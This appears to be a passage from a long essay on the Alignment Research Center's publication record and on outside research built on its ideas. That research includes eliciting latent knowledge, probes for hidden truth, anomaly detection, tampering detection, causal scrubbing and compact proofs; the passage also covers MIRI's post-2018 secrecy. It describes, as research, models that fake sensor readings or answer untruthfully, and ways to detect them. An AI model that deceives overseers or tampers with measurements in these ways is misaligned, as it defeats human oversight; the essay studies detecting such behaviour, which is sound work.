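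Since Christiano led both groups, his reliance on intuition can't be the whole reason that ARC's early researchers didn't carry its work elsewhere. ARC's ideas were also harder for outsiders to try at first. Anyone can quickly learn the rules of a debate and test them on people or models, but ARC had no comparably simple task to offer until it adopted sampling as a benchmark. Irving no longer plans to rely on one approach. In *Reflections on AISI*, he says his new organisation will pursue several approaches to alignment because no single one is very likely to work.

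## What ARC published and who outside it took up the work

ARC's theorists published little, and until 2025 they had not written down several of the hardest questions about their plan. Anyone who wanted to continue the work elsewhere therefore had few texts to show a funder or a new colleague. Outsiders did take up some of ARC's ideas, especially eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. If they chose ELK because ARC had explained it best, the lack of similar explanations probably held back the rest of the agenda.

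### Papers and posts by year

By November 2026 ARC's blog had 28 posts. Two were job advertisements, three were short notices about prizes, and one linked to David Matolcsi's criticism. The other 22 were about research, and six of those presented a paper or a long report. The table counts a paper and the post announcing it as one item.

| Year | Papers and reports | Other research posts | A problem an outsider could start on |
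|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 1 | ELK |
| 2022 | 1 | 5 | Formalising heuristic arguments |
| 2023 | 0 | 1 | Two questions about incomplete matrices |
| 2024 | 3 | 3 | Estimating rare outputs of small language models |
| 2025 | 0 | 2 | Beating random sampling |
| 2026 | 1 | 4 | Explaining the AlgZoo models; the estimation contest |

The count omits essays that researchers published elsewhere under their own names, such as Christiano's account of the worst-case method. Twenty-two items in five years is a respectable output for a team of two to six people, but they came out very unevenly. Between the end of 2022 and June 2024, the only research post on the blog was the one about matrices. Matolcsi joined midway through that period.

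Every year, ARC published problems that outsiders could work on. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) ends with three: find any estimator that meets the paper's list of requirements, formalise as many intuitively valid arguments as possible, and find better ways to estimate how often a logical circuit outputs 1. The two questions from 2023 needed even less background. One was to find a fast way to tell whether the missing entries of a partly known matrix can be filled in so that it could be a table of covariances. ARC offered $5,000 for a solution to either question. It closed the contest after receiving several submissions it found useful but no complete solution.

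ARC seldom published the reasoning that connected such problems to the safety of a powerful AI, so a mathematician could have worked on the matrices for months without learning why ARC cared about them.

Comments on the forum LessWrong give a rough idea of which posts drew people in:

| Post | Date | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| ELK report | December 2021 | 90 |
| ELK prize results | March 2022 | 50 |
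| Link to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* | November 2022 | 2 |
| Prizes for the matrix questions | May 2023 | 52 |
| Low probability estimation | October 2024 | 0 |
| Hilton's overview of ARC's research | October 2024 | 12 |
| Competing with sampling | November 2025 | 11 |
| AlgZoo | January 2026 | 10 |

The three posts with the most comments all concern a problem for which ARC offered money. In the first round of the ELK prize, ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people and gave eight of them a total of $70,000. By the end it had awarded $274,000 in all, including 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. It had offered up to $50,000 for a single proposal, but the largest prize it paid was $20,000.

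### The questions ARC had not written down

When Matolcsi arrived, ARC had not written down many of its key questions, and the public and prospective job applicants knew little about them. He later wrote that he had volunteered to explain them but had not delivered while he worked there. He called this "a big part of the reason" ARC had explained itself so little, and apologised.

ARC supported the recruit's writing throughout, even though most of what he finally published was negative. It then linked to his posts from its blog and suggested that readers start with the first section of Hilton's overview. There is no sign that ARC wanted to hide the weaknesses of its plan. But the recruit's delay could matter so much only because nobody more senior wrote the account instead. In June 2023, an ARC researcher had hoped to publish a fuller case for the agenda within weeks. Xu explained anomaly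 detection in a long podcast interview that July, but Hilton's written overview did not appear until October 2024.

The questions Matolcsi eventually described were basic, and some concern explanations that rely on somebody's goals. For example, the only short explanation for why we expect to find food in a shop is that its staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. An explanation of an AI's behaviour will need similar steps. But "a competent AI is trying to make the cameras show a diamond" is true both of an AI that guards the diamond and of one that fakes the picture. Matolcsi never learned which explanations of this kind ARC would accept.

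Tools raise a similar difficulty. If a model answers questions by searching the web or running code, explaining its success requires explaining why those tools work, and the model's parameters don't contain that information. ARC answered that an explanation should contain as much information about the tools as the model does. Matolcsi could not see how this fitted with ARC's insistence on explaining what really happens rather than what the model predicts will happen.

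He also described a practical problem with ARC's plan to build its explanation alongside the model from the start of training. A company might only be adjusting a base model it had trained years earlier. As he understood ARC's position, this could make the plan unworkable, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

Another of the unwritten questions was in pure mathematics. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in half of their positions. The Hadamard conjecture says that one exists for every size divisible by four. Matolcsi reported that mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but that ARC's team had looked for a simple heuristic argument for it and found none. The no-coincidence principle would be false if the conjecture were true without such an explanation, so ARC was committed to the view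 that the conjecture was either false or had a simple explanation that everyone had missed. Matolcsi called this an awkward belief for an alignment agenda to rest on. The problem also suited outsiders, because it required no knowledge of neural networks, but ARC did not advertise it.

ARC's researchers have since become more open about such gaps. Winer wrote in 2026 that they did not fully understand any non-trivial example of the step that turns a network's structure into advice for an estimator. He said continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

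### Looking for hidden knowledge in language models

The best-known experimental work on ELK came from Collin Burns and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, who introduced contrast-consistent search in December 2022. They cited ARC's report but, unlike ARC, treated the problem as partly solvable through experiments on existing models.

Their method looks for truth inside a model without using any labels. The researchers take a yes-or-no question and feed the model two versions, one ending in "yes" and one ending in "no". A simple probe reads the model's internal state for each version and gives the probability that the statement is true. Call these probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

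(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one version is true. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. With *p*₊ = *p*₋ = 0.5, the total is 0.25, and with 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.01. The researchers also subtract the average difference between the "yes" and "no" versions so that the probe can't just detect which word came last. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

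ARC had already considered training a reporter to be consistent, but objected that a bad reporter might find an easy way to look consistent. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that this was a real problem. They proved that many features besides truth satisfy Burns's conditions equally well. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, the probe often learned to detect the word. When they inserted a fictional character's opinion, it often learned to detect that opinion. The second failure resembles ARC's human simulator, which reports what a person would believe. ARC had therefore predicted in theory a failure that later occurred in an experiment, which is good evidence that outsiders could have learned from its failure stories.

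Burns moved to OpenAI, where he and his colleagues studied the related question of whether a weak supervisor can draw out what a stronger model knows. In December 2023 they reported that their best method for training GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model brought it close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. OpenAI dissolved the team behind this work in 2024, and Arb Research found no named successor in its 2025 review.

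EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory known for releasing open language models, took up ARC's work most visibly, putting ELK in the title of a paper. In 2023 Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues trained "quirky" models that make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appears in the prompt. These models encoded the right answer internally but did not output it. The researchers built 12 datasets and tested whether probes could still find the right answer, which they could check against labels.

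They scored each method by how reliably it ranked true statements above false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in score between contexts where the model was truthful and those where it was not, and 75% on questions harder than those used in training. These results are encouraging for practical purposes but don't refute ARC's counterexample. Bob's mistakes followed simple rules the researchers had chosen, whereas ARC worried about a model that knows things no human could label.

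Redwood Research worked on a version closer to the story of the diamond. In 2023 Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues released four text datasets in which several measurements indicate a good outcome, but sometimes only because of tampering. They presented detecting the tampering as a special case of ELK. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left a lot of room for improvement.

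### Anomaly detection outside ARC

Outsiders also tried mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's proposal to flag outputs that look normal but arise for an unusual reason. In the same paper on quirky models, EleutherAI's researchers built a detector that scored 0.95 at telling untruthful from truthful behaviour. In April 2025, David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Belrose published a broader test of many kinds of detector. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They thought the technique might be useful where the stakes are low, but would need real advances before anyone could depend on it where the stakes are higher. No continuation of the project in 2026 has turned up.

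Erik Jenner, who posted the link to ARC's 2022 paper on LessWrong, became one of the main outside researchers on this problem. He worked on it with Oliver Daniels and others, and Xu commented on a draft of their list of projects. In November 2024, three years after the ELK report, Daniels published a long post on concrete ways to estimate what neural networks do from their structure. He connected ARC's ideas with existing interpretability methods, but warned readers not to treat the post as an accurate account of ARC's thinking, which even a committed outsider still had to guess at.

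Jenner seems to have moved on too. In its 2025 review, Arb Research lists him at Google DeepMind and among the people who work on monitoring models' written reasoning.

### Causal scrubbing and compact proofs

Interpretability researchers share ARC's need for a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in December 2022, describes one test. A hypothesis about how a network works implies that some internal values don't matter for a given input. The test replaces those values with ones from other inputs and checks whether the network still behaves the same way. Redwood used it to refine its accounts of two small models, one that completes repeated patterns in text and one that checks whether brackets balance.

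ARC's first paper on heuristic arguments appeared only weeks before Redwood published causal scrubbing. The two organisations knew each other's work, so they may have influenced each other. But Redwood started from the question of how to evaluate an interpretation, which its researchers could easily have reached without ARC, so causal scrubbing is better described as parallel work than as work derived from ARC's. Redwood has since turned mainly to AI control.

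Compact proofs have a much clearer connection to ARC's work. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others studied whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove how well it performs, using small transformers that pick out the largest number in a list. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers and four positions, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 17 million, and each extra position multiplies the total by 64.

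Gross explained the alternative in AXRP episode 40 (2025). A program calculates a lower limit on the network's accuracy from its parameters, and a written argument shows that the limit is valid whatever the parameters are. If nobody understands how the network works, the program has to test input lists one at a time. Testing half of them and getting only right answers proves that the accuracy is at least 50%, and no more. Researchers who partly understand the network can write a program that groups the lists, for example by their largest and next largest numbers, and works out the worst possible result for each group.

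Gross first sets a budget, such as a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of possible inputs at each position. He then looks for the most informative way to divide the cases that stays within that budget.

The team tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful accounts of a network gave tighter limits on its accuracy. The main obstacle was noise, the many small effects in a network that roughly cancel out. A worst-case proof may have to assume that they all push in the wrong direction, and in large networks these errors build up until the proof guarantees almost nothing. Gross and his colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones about typical cases, which is very close to what ARC wants.

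ARC was involved from early on, so this was not entirely outside work. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC as a supporter of the project. ARC expected provable guarantees to be unworkable for large networks in the long run, but thought the work was a useful step toward something better. Gabe Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same network.

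Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross then applied compact proofs to networks that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. For the group they studied most closely, their proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu later joined ARC, which thus gained a researcher from the most successful outside project related to heuristic explanations.

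Gross told AXRP that he had first wanted proofs for their own sake, but came to see them mainly as a way to grade explanations. An AI that interprets networks automatically could aim for a short proof with a tight limit, a target that is hard to cheat. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also recommends compact proofs, because they reward accuracy and simplicity together. Gross had found no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, so he was more hopeful about them than ARC. In 2025 he was advising projects that aimed to train away meaningless noise and leading another on crosscoders, tools that describe a network's activity across all its layers as a combination of a few features. It is unclear whether any of these projects is still running in 2026.

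### Why outsiders chose ELK

ELK drew the most outside work of any of ARC's problems. ARC had also explained it most fully, which seems to have helped. Heuristic explanations attracted far less outside work. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), ARC's researchers found little earlier work outside their own that tried to formalise this kind of estimation. The closest they named was something the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in 2012, before ARC existed.

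But ELK had other advantages. It came first, so outsiders have had almost five years to work on it, and ARC spent over $250,000 on proposals. More importantly, anyone with a language model could test a simplified version within weeks. Burns and the researchers at EleutherAI did this by giving up the worst-case standard. Researchers outside ARC took up the question of how to find out what a model knows, but mostly did not adopt ARC's method for answering it.

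The matrix questions help to separate these factors. ARC stated them completely, offered a prize and got 52 comments, but nobody seems to have built a line of research on them. A clear problem can attract many people briefly without giving them a reason to stay. By contrast, the 2022 blog posts on mechanistic anomaly detection gave outsiders a reason to care but no precise definition, and the researchers who took it up created their own tests.

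Outsiders responded quickly when ARC gave them an exact task in its 2026 contest. The blogger jamesrahenry described the task to general readers in one paragraph. One entrant in the first phase, who did much of his work with commercial AI models, published a record of 69 approaches he had tried and abandoned, with the measurements that ruled them out. Outsiders have also begun to examine the reasoning behind the task. In August 2026, Zach Allen published a short post about what he considered a gap between ARC's motivation and its formal definitions.

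None of this outside work has yet become a lasting programme comparable to Vanessa Kosoy's, which grew from MIRI's published problems. EleutherAI came closest, directing its own research for more than a year, but that work seems to have stopped. Several able people worked on ARC's published questions for a year or two before moving to problems they found more promising.

ARC's own staff already knew the unpublished questions, so sparse publication can't have deprived them of ideas. It could only have made it harder for them to find collaborators, readers and funding after they left.

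### MIRI's secrecy after 2018

Explanations based on publication have trouble accounting for MIRI, which kept much of its research secret but whose people founded agendas anyway. In November 2018 Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless it had a particular reason to release them. He worried that some might speed up the development of dangerous AI, and he wanted researchers to be able to follow an idea without first deciding whether it would be safe to share. ARC never seems to have had such a policy, and it tells readers that its research is available through its blog.

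MIRI's earlier publications mostly resolve the difficulty. Its technical agenda, research workshops and public forum all came before the announcement. By then, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor had left MIRI, and Kosoy had been working on its public problems for years.

Abram Demski is a harder case, because he stayed at MIRI for more than five years under the policy. But the problem he took with him had been public since MIRI's first workshop. *Embedded Agency* came out in the same autumn as the announcement, and Scott Garrabrant went on publishing his main theories afterwards. The secrecy mostly affected the research push of 2017, which Soares later judged largely a failure. No independent agenda is known to have grown out of that withheld work. The lack of publication could explain this, but a lack of success in the research could explain it equally well.

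The empirical programmes fit this explanation less well. MIRI's secrecy policy did not stop Evan Hubinger from publishing the 2019 paper on deceptive alignment with colleagues. Buck Shlegeris's work on AI control doesn't depend on any earlier MIRI publication, since people who find a new problem have less need for published work on the previous one.

Researchers who want to continue in theory need a published record most when they have to persuade strangers. When Demski asked for donations in August 2024, potential donors could read ten years of material on his subject, some of it by him. Matolcsi left ARC five months later, when the only recent overview of its plan was one Hilton had written three months earlier. A fuller record would not have helped Matolcsi much, though, because he didn't believe in the plan.
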